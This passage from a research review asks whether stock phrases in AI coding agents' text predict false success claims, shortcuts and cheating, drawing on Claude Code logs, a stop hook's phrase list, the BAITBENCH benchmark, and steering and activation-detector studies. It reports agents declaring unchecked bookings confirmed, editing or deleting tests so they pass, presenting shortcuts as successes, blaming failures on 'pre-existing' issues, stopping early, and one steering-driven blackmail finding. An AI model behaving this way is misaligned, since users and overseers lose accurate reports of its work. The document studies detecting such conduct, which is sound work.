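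Judges can also catch false claims by checking them against the tool calls alone. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights and wrote "Perfect!" without looking at the page to see whether its click had worked. It then added both flights to a real calendar as "confirmed" and told the user the booking was complete. The study's model judge could generally identify such cases this way.

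#### What remains of the case for word-based detectors

Advani's detectors and FaithDetector were tested on different data and scored with different metrics (AUROC and macro-F1), so their scores don't show which is better. But the main reason to prefer word-based detectors was that judges failed, and that reason is now much weaker because a current model with clear instructions and good records can find most false claims. It can also identify the claim and the evidence against it, whereas a word-based detector only scores the whole conversation.

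Word-based detectors are still far faster than a model judge. Advani's decision trees take about 1 millisecond per conversation, compared with about 4 seconds for the judge. A company with millions of conversations could use the detectors to decide which ones a judge should read first. Advani recommends them for this sorting, not as an automatic alarm. The company would also need labelled conversations from its own setting, because the detectors transfer badly between domains.

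For coding agents, the records usually exist and each false claim can lead to several further exchanges with the developer, so checking claims against the records seems the better default. The two methods can also be combined. Using the scores of Advani's detector and the best judge together raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, even though that judge was weak.

### When the misleading words come from a tool

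An agent's false claim can also come from a tool's output. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive with 17,807 documents. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 matches, but the tool fetched at most 20 and its output didn't include the limit. An agent that told the user there were 20 documents would be repeating what it had read.

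In October 2026, Jeffries tested how much this wording matters. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions from the output of a single search. The output had two versions with the same search results, one that stated an important fact clearly and one that left it out or misstated it. The main results cover 960 answers.

| What the misleading wording hid | Overclaims with misleading wording | Overclaims with clear wording |
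| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| An ID number belonged to a document, not a page scan | 100% | 94% |

Clearer wording almost eliminated the first two kinds of overclaim and greatly reduced the third. It had little effect on the fourth, where the user asked for a scan's ID but the tool supplied only a document's ID. Most answers presented the document's ID as the scan's, even when the tool's output labelled it as a document ID.

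The experiment doesn't show that stating the missing fact was enough, because some of the clear versions also contained instructions. In the partial search example, the clear version includes an instruction not to report that the term is absent, while the misleading version includes permission to report it. The agents also couldn't run more searches, as a real agent could. Jeffries chose defects that were known to cause trouble, so the percentages don't show how often tools mislead agents in practice.

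The result still matters for anyone looking for phrases that predict poor work. If a tool is updated to print "showing the first 20 of 4,772", the agent may stop reporting "found 20 documents" and write something more careful, even though the model is the same. A phrase that predicted overclaiming before the update might then disappear or no longer predict it.

Tool output also affects whether an agent mentions a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials with no inserted fault. So an agent's silence about problems is much weaker evidence of good work when its tools can fail without an error message.

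Misleading tool output is a problem for record-checking judges too, because the judge may rely on the same text as the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. In Jeffries's tests of the first three kinds of defect, model judges accepted a false answer in all 90 trials when they saw the misleading output, and rejected the same answers in all 90 when they saw the clear output.

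Jeffries then had two judges assess each of 46 false answers that agents had written from misleading output. When the judges saw only that output and had to decide whether it supported the answer, they accepted 96%. Changing only the question, to whether the answer was correct, made no real difference (98%), while adding only the missing facts reduced acceptance to 61%. When the judges had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted none.

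## Phrases that accompany shortcuts, deferral and early stopping

Agents use stock phrases such as "the simplest fix", "pre-existing", "for now", "a good stopping point" and "should I continue?" when they take an easier route or leave something undone. The most detailed evidence comes from one programmer's Claude Code logs, the basis of a widely reported complaint in April 2026.

Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, filed the complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Fortune (2026) reported that several other heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. The analysis behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026), uses the logs of the programmer Ben Vanik. It covers 6,852 session files and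 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April, from four projects involving difficult low-level work such as GPU drivers. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the report.

### What changed in the logs

The report divides the two months into four periods and compares the agent's behaviour in each.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
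| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6–2.0 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| "Simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | not given | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The first two rows come from tool records, so they don't depend on anything the agent wrote. Editing an unread file is a fair sign of corner-cutting. In some cases Claude inserted new code between a comment and the function it described, apparently because Claude hadn't seen where the comment ended.

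The change in reading is large, but the quality of the work was not the only difference between the periods. The tasks also differed, and different tasks need different amounts of reading. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects.

The early logs also seem to be incomplete. The report lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to Anthropic's API, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. It lists 119,341 API requests in March and attributes much of the eightyfold rise to wasted work. Missing February data probably explains some of that rise, and the baseline for every other measure may have gaps too.

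### Did "simplest" become more common?

The evidence on "simplest" is weaker than the evidence on reading, partly because the report counts the word per 1,000 tool calls. Reading a file is a tool call, so an agent that reads less makes fewer calls for each change. The rate of any word per 1,000 calls then goes up even if the agent writes exactly as before.

Edits were 7.1% of tool calls in the first period and 15.4% in the third. When measured against edits instead of calls, use of "simplest" fell slightly, from about 38 to 31 per 1,000 edits. User interruptions still roughly tripled, from about 13 to 38 per 1,000 edits. The number of words the agent wrote would be a better denominator for a word count than either edits or calls, but the report doesn't give it.

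The baseline is also small. The published percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first period, and so only about 44 uses of "simplest". Those uses probably weren't independent, since Claude wrote the word six times within two hours in a later period.

Even a well-measured rise would only show a difference between periods, but a tell has to distinguish turns within a period. If an agent wrote "simplest" more often in March and also skipped more reading, the turns with the word could still be as careful as the turns without it. Someone could test this with Vanik's logs by comparing the share of unread edits in March turns that contain "simplest" with the share in those that don't.

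The report comes closest to this with its two-hour window, in which Claude wrote "simplest" six times while producing code that it later called "lazy and wrong", "rushed" and "sloppy" when corrected. That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one window, chosen as an illustration.

The totals imply that Claude used "simplest" about 455 times between 8 and 23 March, when it made 5,028 edits to files it hadn't recently read. Even if each use had accompanied a different one of those edits, the word wouldn't have helped identify the other 91%. This estimate is rough because one message can precede several edits, but the word must have been absent from many careless edits.

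The word "simplest" could also have come from Claude Code's own instructions. *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, a script by the programmer roman01la, rewrites those instructions, and one of the lines it replaces begins "Try the simplest approach first." If Anthropic added that line during the two months, "simplest" might have spread because the agent was repeating its prompt. The line might also have caused real shortcuts. In that case "simplest" would predict shortcuts, but only while the instructions included that line.

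#### The 642% figure

The report's 642% increase in "simplest" is in Vanik's prompts, not in Claude's output. An appendix compares the words Vanik used as the user before and after 8 March, and the rate of "simplest" rises from 0.01 to 0.09 per 1,000 words.

The earlier prompts contain 318,515 words and the later ones 203,906, so these rates correspond to about 4 and 19 uses, which reproduce the 642% exactly. The report calls this "regular vocabulary", but 19 uses in 3,975 prompts is only one use per 209 prompts. Vanik may well have been complaining about Claude's habit of choosing the simplest fix, as the report suggests. If so, the word is a small piece of evidence about pushback, but it doesn't show how often Claude wrote it.

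### The stop hook and its phrase list

Vanik also wrote a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to end its turn and can make it continue. Its purpose was to catch Claude giving up. It works as follows:

1. When Claude tries to end its turn, Claude Code passes its last message to the script.
2. If the hook has already blocked Claude once in that turn, the script lets it stop. This prevents an endless loop.
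3. Otherwise, the script compares the message with 49 patterns in a fixed order, ignoring capital letters.
4. At the first match, it blocks the stop and sends Claude the correction attached to that pattern. For "good stopping point", the correction begins "Is the task done? If not, continue working."
5. If nothing matches, Claude stops normally.

The report sorts the matches into five categories.

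| Category | Matches, 8–25 March | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership dodging (blaming a failure on something else) | 73 | "pre-existing", "not my change" |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "shall I proceed", "would you like me to continue" |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "good place to stop", "good stopping point" |
| Known-limitation labelling | 14 | "known issue", "left as an exercise" |
| Session-length excuses | 4 | "getting long", "lengthy session" |

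The hook matches strings of characters, regardless of what the sentence means. "I found and fixed an existing bug" would trigger it, and so would "this failure is not pre-existing, my edit caused it". A remark that a function is "getting long" counts as an excuse about session length.

The order of the patterns also affects the totals. Ownership phrases come first, so if a model blames a pre-existing failure and then asks "should I continue?" in the same message, the message counts only as ownership dodging. Permission-seeking may therefore have been more common than the table shows.

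#### The totals don't agree

The figure of 173 instances in 17 days comes from the report's total number of matches. The report's five categories add up to 149, which leaves 24 matches unaccounted for. A separate list of daily counts adds up to 176, more than the overall total, even though it is supposed to cover only projects connected with IREE, a compiler for machine-learning programs.

The report also errs in listing "natural checkpoint" as an example of premature stopping, because that phrase matches none of the 49 patterns in the published script. Either an earlier version of the script had a different list, or Claude supplied an example that the hook would have missed.

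These discrepancies are small and don't change the general picture, but they matter because Claude did the counting. Its interpretations need the same care. The report calls admissions such as "That was lazy and wrong" unprompted, but says in the same sentence that they came after the user had pointed out the problem. Models concede like this when challenged, even when they were right.

#### Was there a hook to fire before 8 March?

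According to the report, the hook fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This sounds like the report's strongest evidence, but the hook could have been silent before that date only because Vanik hadn't written the script yet.

The report doesn't say when Vanik wrote the hook, but it describes the hook as a response to the decline, says he added every phrase after a specific incident, and calls the hook "unnecessary" in the good period. This suggests that he wrote it in March, in which case the earlier zero isn't evidence about Claude.

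Another row of the report shows that Vanik had to correct ownership dodging 6 times before 8 March and 13 times after. Claude was therefore already blaming failures on other causes before then, although the report claims elsewhere that it never did. An increase from 6 to 13 is also much smaller than one from 0 to 173.

A fairer comparison would run the same 49 patterns over every stored final message since January and divide the matches by the number of turns. It would still be biased toward finding more matches in March, because the patterns come from what Claude wrote in the incidents that prompted the list. The list would miss any messages from February in which Claude gave up in different words.

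#### Matches are not confirmed failures

The report calls the hook's matches "violations" and treats their number as a measure of quality. This is circular, because a turn counts as bad only because it contains a listed phrase. Nobody checked how many of the 173 turns contained work that Claude should have continued, so the hook's precision is unknown. Its recall is also unknown, because the hook did not log turns in which Claude gave up without using a listed phrase.

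For "pre-existing", Vanik replaced the check with a rule. The hook sends Claude a message that all tests pass in the original code, so any failure must be Claude's fault. This is a reasonable policy for someone who wants the tests fixed no matter who broke them, but the message isn't always true. The report describes concurrent agents running into each other's broken output. An agent in that situation could correctly report that a failure existed before its changes and still trigger the hook.

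The hook came close to collecting much better evidence. Every time it fired, it prompted Claude to continue without giving it any real help, which is close to the most direct test of giving up. But the report records only that Claude had to continue. Recording how often Claude then finished the task would have given the matches a label that didn't depend on wording. A proper test would also need to block some turns that contained none of the phrases, to see how often Claude had more to do in those.

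Other users had noticed some of the same phrases. In the Hacker News discussion of the complaint, one user called "simplest fix" a cue to stop the agent immediately, including when using Opus 4.6 through other products. Another ran programs that scanned the agent's reasoning text and interrupted the agent when "pragmatic" or "pre-existing issue" appeared. Because several people complained about the same words independently, the words are worth testing. But users are likely to remember a phrase better when it came before a disaster than when it came before a sensible repair.

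### Anthropic's reply about hidden reasoning

The report attributes the decline to reduced reasoning, which it calls thinking. It estimates that the typical block of reasoning text shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February and 560 in early March. The reasoning text then disappeared from Vanik's logs between 5 and 12 March, and the report links this to the drop in quality.

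Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that the model still reasoned as before and only the display of its reasoning had changed. A new setting hid the reasoning in Claude Code, and local transcripts no longer stored it. Claude may therefore have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs.

This answers the claim about the disappearance but not the estimated decline before it, which came when all the reasoning text was still visible. Cherny attributed that to changes in the defaults. From 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, the model decided for itself how long to reason. On 3 March, Anthropic also lowered the default effort setting to medium. Vanik wrote in the same discussion that he had turned off the first change and set effort to the maximum, so the two accounts still conflict. (Anthropic later traced the wider complaints to three product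 changes.)

The launch date matters more for the phrase counts than the dispute does. It falls within the two weeks the report uses as its good baseline, so the model may have changed partway through them.

Hidden reasoning could also distort the counts of any phrase that Claude uses while reasoning. In the report, visible self-corrections such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" rose from 8.2 to 26.6 per 1,000 tool calls. If the early counts included reasoning text, the later periods had less text to search, and the real increase was larger. But one user in the discussion described reasoning leaking into Claude's visible output, including a code patch. Such leaks would raise the visible count even if Claude wasn't correcting itself more often.

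Vanik called the hook's phrases "strong indicators of shallow thinking". His logs show that the agent read less before editing, but they provide only suggestive evidence about the phrases. They don't show that a turn containing one was worse than the turn before it.

### When "for now" is honest

All the phrases on these lists are normal in good engineering. Programmers postpone work, keep old interfaces alive and ask before doing something risky. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure*, a June 2026 essay by a developer who runs several agents at once, is unusually clear about this, even though the developer keeps a long list of suspicious phrases and searches for them with hooks.

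The essay divides the phrases into four families according to how they justify doing less:

- **Timing**, such as "for now", "as a first pass" and "can revisit later".
- **Architecture**, such as "backward compatible", "minimal diff" and "low-risk path".
- **Closure**, such as "out of scope", "mostly there" and "follow-up cleanup".
- **Decisions**, such as "your call?" and "execute or defer?", which return a choice to a user who has already made it.

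According to the essay, "for now" is honest when there is a concrete next step with a named owner and a date. Without those, it may describe a permanent gap as temporary. "Backward compatible" (older code will still work) is a real constraint if other people's programs depend on the current behaviour. In a project with one user, it may only be a reason to avoid the work of changing over. The essay's test is whether someone could produce evidence for the constraint that the phrase names.

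The same test works for the phrases in Vanik's hook, although the evidence differs from phrase to phrase.

| Phrase | Honest if | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "pre-existing" | the failure doesn't come from the agent's edits | run the test on the code as it was before them |
| "for now" | somebody will finish the work | look for a next step, an owner and a date |
| "backward compatible" | other code relies on the old behaviour | find that code |
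| "known limitation" | there is a technical reason it can't be fixed | ask for the reason and test it |
| "good stopping point" | everything the user asked for exists | compare the files with the request |
| "should I continue?" | the next step needs a decision the user hasn't made | reread the user's instructions |

These checks show only whether the phrase is accurate. An agent that correctly calls a failure "pre-existing" may still be wrong to stop if the user asked for all tests to pass.

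In the essay's main example, a check revealed much more than a phrase did. An agent working on part of a software release ran out of time and returned a report that amounted to "stalled with substantial progress", about 80% complete. It had written 2,700 lines of new code, which the developer nearly accepted. Comparing the work with the original request then showed that a request-routing component, a web interface panel and a test file were missing. Two other agents in the same round returned similar reports with similar gaps.

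"Stalled with substantial progress" is now on the developer's list. Yet the agent had stalled and there was a lot of new code, so the report was true, though incomplete. The developer found the gaps by following an existing rule, which was to compare the files with the request whenever an agent returned without a clean success. That rule would have worked just as well if the agent had written "nearly done" or nothing at all.

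The developer accepts that the hooks flag honest uses, and would rather review a false alarm than miss a shortcut. A hook also blocked the developer's own draft of instructions for an agent because it contained "for now".

#### Adding a condition to the phrase

A script can do this check crudely by looking at what the agent did before it wrote the phrase. *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates* describes a hook for agents that hand decisions back to the user with questions such as "Which approach would you prefer?". The hook blocks the agent only if the message contains such a phrase and the transcript shows that the agent had already gathered information with its tools. The reasoning is that a question asked before any research is probably a request for clarification, while the same question after several searches may be an attempt to avoid making a recommendation.

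This should remove some false alarms, but coding agents use tools in almost every session, so the condition will usually be met. It also doesn't account for the best reason to ask, which is that an agent can read every file in a project and still not know whether its user would rather save money or time, or whether it may delete a customer's data. Such questions are still legitimate after the agent has done research, though the research makes them better informed.

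### Agents that describe their own shortcuts

The phrases so far make an easier route sound reasonable, but agents also sometimes describe a shortcut outright. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do this. In this benchmark, released in August 2026, agents build models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent can see its score on a public test, and each task contains a shortcut that raises this score without improving predictions on new data.

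In one task, for example, the public test data include the same entities (such as users or devices) as the training data, so a program can look up an entity's earlier results instead of learning to predict them. A hidden test with new entities reveals this shortcut because those entities have no earlier results to look up.

Seven agents produced 1,258 judged runs, and two model judges agreed that the agent submitted a shortcut in 681 of them. Another model then read what the agent had written in each of those 681 runs.

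| What the agent's prose contained | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Discussed only overfitting or generalization | 225 | 33.0% |
| No sign of awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| No usable prose | 6 | 0.9% |

In 404 runs (59.3%), the agent either named the shortcut or questioned its validity. The paper also reports awareness of any kind in 92.4% of runs, but this includes the 225 runs in which the agent made only general remarks about overfitting, a routine topic in machine learning.

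The agents differed greatly in how they described their shortcuts. When DeepSeek V4 Pro took a shortcut, it presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of runs and questioned it in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. A search for expressions of concern would catch about a third of Sonnet's shortcuts and almost none of DeepSeek's.

These results can't show that naming a shortcut predicts taking it, because Prasad and colleagues analysed the prose only in runs where the agent had taken the shortcut. An honest agent might name the same shortcut to explain why it avoided it, and half of all runs included an instruction to report suspected shortcuts in the final write-up. The 59.3% is a form of recall, and calculating precision would require the same analysis of the honest runs.

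The write-up's template may also have encouraged disclosure, because it called for two to four sentences on the final solution and "why it worked best". If a solution worked because the same entities appeared in both sets of data, an accurate answer had to mention that. A user who knows some machine learning can spot the problem in such an answer without a list of suspicious phrases, but the words that reveal it will be different for every kind of task.

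The benchmark can't test phrases such as "good stopping point", because its instructions tell the agent never to pause and ask whether it should keep going. They also tell it that simpler solutions are better when all else is equal, so "simplest" would be a poor warning sign here for the same reason as in Claude Code.

Prasad and colleagues also tested instructions that warned against shortcuts. The rate of shortcuts fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but the agents' descriptions changed much more. The researchers compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent took a shortcut both with and without the warning. The warning reduced the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success from 55.5% to 36.6%, and raised the share in which it questioned the shortcut's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%.

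## Whether the words reflect a state that drives the action

Prasad and colleagues tested a warning that changed agents' wording more than their behaviour, so a phrase can accompany an action in one setting but occur without it in another. How easily this happens depends on what connected the phrase to the action.

Suppose an agent fails the same test ten times, writes "I've been going in circles", and then edits the test so that it passes. The sentence might predict the edit for any of these reasons:

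- **State.** Repeated failure has changed something inside the model that makes both the sentence and the edit more likely.
- **Text.** The sentence itself makes the edit more likely, because a model chooses each word based on all the text so far, including its own.
- **Task.** The task is impossible, so agents often complain about it and often cheat on it. Among runs of that task, the ones with the complaint contain no more cheating than the others.

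| Experiment | If the state explains the link | If the text explains it | If the task explains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the sentence and let the agent continue | The action stays the same | The action changes | The action stays the same |
| Change the internal state | The wording and the action both change | The action changes only if the wording does | They have no reason to change together |
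| Compare runs of the same task | The link remains | The link remains | The link disappears |

These explanations can be true together. The first experiment does not fully separate them, because a model computes its internal state from the text and a new sentence can also change that state.

### Reading and changing a state

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for the pattern that corresponds to confidence, for example, by subtracting the average activations in doubtful cases from the average in confident ones. The result is called a "direction". They can then measure how strongly new activations point in that direction, or add it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering.

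Activations recorded during a doubtful sentence aren't enough to show whether a state of doubt drives the model's action, since they may indicate doubt simply because the sentence contains it. Steering provides better evidence because the researcher changes the state and can observe how the model then acts.

### "Wait" before and after the model settles

If models write "wait" when they are really reconsidering, the word should become rare once a model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics, logic and science questions with three open models. The researchers cut off each response's reasoning after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how probable its answer was. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest jump in that probability.

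The answer was usually settled well before the reasoning ended. Gemma 4 often reached this boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common sentence openings both before and after the boundary, and no marker shifted in the same direction across all three models. A "wait" therefore doesn't reliably show that the answer is still undecided.

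The text after the boundary also had less effect on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers only after it. But altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so I wouldn't call the later text irrelevant. The study kept only responses where reasoning had substantially helped the model, and it didn't test agents.

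Other evidence suggests that such words carry some information about a response as a whole. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations. In responses where the detector was at least 90% confident throughout, 1.5% of reasoning steps were reconsiderations, compared with 3.3% in other responses. The comparison mixes easy and hard questions, so question difficulty could explain the difference.

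The timing is much less clear. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the predicted answer on one benchmark but not on another. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the changes, as they would if the words influenced the model. These patterns changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues used different time windows.

### Rewriting the sentence or changing the confidence

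*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to directly testing a model's internal state against its text. The study covered three 32-billion-parameter models. In about 87% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer but typically repeated it several times, often writing "wait" or "but" in between.

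The researchers asked the model to rate its confidence after each proposal and used the ratings to find a confidence direction. They then took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and tried three changes: replacing the proposal with a confident sentence, adding a confident sentence after it, or steering the model towards confidence at the proposal's last token. The table shows by how many percentage points each one changed the probability that the next word was a backtracking word.

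| Model | Confident replacement | Added confident sentence | Confidence steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | +1.0 | −2.7 | −47.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.9 | −13.9 | −70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | −6.2 | −31.0 | −70.8 |

Changing the state had a much larger effect here than changing the words. But changing the words had a larger effect on whether the model finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens. Adding a confident sentence raised the share of cases in which it did by 16 to 44 percentage points, compared with 10 to 26 for steering the state. Part of the sentence's effect came from adding any sentence, since a neutral one raised the share by 6 to 24 points.

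Replacing a model's final proposal with a hedged version also raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points, about as much as moderate steering towards low confidence did. The wording itself therefore causes at least some backtracking. The strength of a sentence and the strength of steering can't be measured on a common scale, so the study can't show which matters more in ordinary use.

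The words can also change without much change in the state. Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking words about as well as the confidence direction did, but moved the model's stated confidence only 9–29% as far. Suppressing "wait" this way would therefore leave most of the doubt in place.

When the researchers kept steering towards confidence after a proposal, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and made about four fewer further proposals. Accuracy fell only slightly, so much of the backtracking this removed was evidently unnecessary. Steering from the start of the response was riskier. It lowered Olmo's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 80.8% to 75.8%.

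A model can also stop for reasons other than confidence. Some unsteered responses ended with a phrase such as "Given how much time I have spent" and then an answer that the model had not expressed confidence in. Such phrases may be a sign of giving up, but the paper doesn't report how often those answers were wrong.

#### When a favourite word changes later behaviour

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that represents being on the right track. They derived it from a game in which a player guesses a hidden rule from feedback. On mathematics problems, activation along this direction dropped sharply just before the model backtracked, and steering it down caused more backtracking.

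They then trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When they told a copy to use its preferred word in function and variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Steering the original model towards "on the right track" had the same effect. Unrelated words made little difference, and copies trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

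This is good evidence that a word can affect later work on the same task. However, the experiment measured how much the model explained its code, not whether the code was correct. It also created the preference deliberately. Ordinary training can reward particular words by accident, as it did with "goblin", but the experiment doesn't show whether those words also make a model more confident.

Feng and colleagues' earlier experiment supports the text explanation more directly, because deleting failed attempts from a model's reasoning improved its answers. But deleting text doesn't always affect performance much. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) reports that models largely kept their performance without the half of their reasoning steps that had the least causal influence.

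### Wrong reasoning that stays uncertain

In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, from about two million synthetic stories. In one test, they used the directions to follow Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 698 mathematics and science questions.

Right and wrong responses started out similarly uncertain. The right ones stayed somewhat less uncertain and then became sharply more confident near the end, while the wrong ones remained uncertain throughout. The model's state near the end therefore seems to help predict errors, even though the word "wait" at that point may mean little.

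This comparison doesn't show that uncertainty caused the errors, because it pools easy and hard questions. The readings also come from the reasoning text, so they may partly measure hesitant wording. The researchers add that a high reading for one concept can come from a related one, and they treat their readings as evidence for a concept rather than proof.

The same study followed coding agents on tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. The reading for fear rose over the session in all three models. The paper doesn't compare agents that cheated with agents that didn't, so the rise could be a response to failure and have no effect on cheating.

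### A state that builds up before cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Breaking Bad*. They built a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions for writing them ruled out emotional words. The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so an honest agent would have to report that it couldn't succeed.

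In the ten turns before an agent first edited a test, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size, compared with a rise of only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. Both groups had impossible tasks, so impossibility alone can't explain the difference. The rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77, which is useful but far from decisive. The reading also had no clear danger level, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

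Steering the model by subtracting the direction cut cheating from 97% to 39% on one task, and adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87% on another. When the researchers added it, the agent also wrote more about frustration and failure, and said it had "been going in circles".

This is the best evidence for the state explanation, because one change inside the model affected both the words and the action. It has some weaknesses:

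- The paper illustrates the change in language with examples and gives no counts.
- The agent's new words may have contributed to the cheating, because the experiment didn't hold the text fixed while changing the state.
- The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise.
- Subtracting a direction for nostalgia also reduced cheating, to 83%, so part of the effect may not be specific to failure. A random direction had no effect.

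The result also varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating, but readings were as high in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated. In Gemma 4, steering made no difference on a business task where the rules didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was cheating.

Stronger steering eliminated cheating in Qwen but had a worse side effect. In 13 of 20 runs, the agent repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after reading that it had failed.

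### Desperation without desperate words

If a state drives cheating, it may not show in the text. The best-known evidence on this is Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion concepts, by Sofroniew and colleagues. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how the researchers used short stories to build directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased both blackmail and cheating on tasks.

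Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that cheating driven by desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text. A search for distressed language would miss these cases, and the finding does not show how common they are.

None of this requires the model to feel anything. Williams argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish functional emotions from similar possibilities such as role-play. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used the same representations for its own character, the user and people in stories, so a high reading for desperation may reflect a character in the text.

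An agent's wording can also be calm before it cheats. In an unsteered run from *Breaking Bad*, the agent reasoned that the test had "a typo" and supplied a corrected value. Like an agent that calls a problem "pre-existing", it blamed something other than its own work. A list of distressed phrases would not include "a typo".

Agents often don't explain the problem clearly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 264 cases of cheating by three models on impossible coding tasks, and the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 (27%). GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its coding runs. Across models and levels of pressure, stated willingness correlated only weakly with cheating (0.30), but with 15 data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong.

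### HackTrace and detection from internal states

A detector that reads activations might catch shortcuts that the agent never mentions. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one using 173,561 sessions in which Qwen3-8B solved programming problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the sessions for shortcuts such as deleting tests or printing expected answers, and rules labelled the rest. Failed attempts at a shortcut counted too.

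The researchers scored each detector by comparing good and bad sessions on the same problem.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC within a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HackTrace, combined | Activations and features of the final files | 0.997 |
| HackTrace, activations only | Activations while the model writes | 0.987 |
| Logistic regression | 22 features of the final files | 0.985 |
| CodeBERT | Text of the final files | 0.969 |
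| TF-IDF | Text of the final files | 0.953 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | The model's own judgment when asked | 0.785 |

The activations beat the text-based detectors, but 22 simple features of the code did almost as well. TF-IDF and CodeBERT used the finished code and tests, not the agent's messages, so the comparison doesn't show whether activations are better than phrases such as "the simplest fix".

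It also doesn't show that a hidden state came before the shortcut. While a model is deleting a test, its activations reflect the deletion. Although one version of the detector could use information from earlier turns, it scored only 0.65 after the first 10% of the final turn and 0.83 halfway through. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the model writing the shortcut.

The main prompts told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so the data can't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary work. Detection also transferred unevenly to a different programming benchmark, where the activation-only detector in the table fell to 0.634 while another version scored 0.917.

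A more basic limit for most users is that activation-based detectors need access to the model's internals. A company can build them for its own models, and anyone can build them for open models, but a programmer who uses Claude or GPT through a coding tool has only the text and the tool records.

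## Whether a tell survives a change of model or version

Someone who has only the text and the tool records can still collect warning phrases from past sessions, but those phrases may stop predicting poor work when the agent changes. The user may switch to another model family, for example from Claude to GPT, or the developer may release a new version in the same family. The harness may also change while the model stays the same. Developers often adjust the harness for a new model, so both change at once and it can be hard to tell which change is responsible.

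### Another model family

Advani ran the most direct test of whether word-based detection works on an unfamiliar model. Advani trained the detectors of false success on conversations from seven of the eight models, tested them on the eighth, and repeated this until each model had been the one left out. The table compares the average AUROC from these tests with the results for a random split and for unseen tasks.

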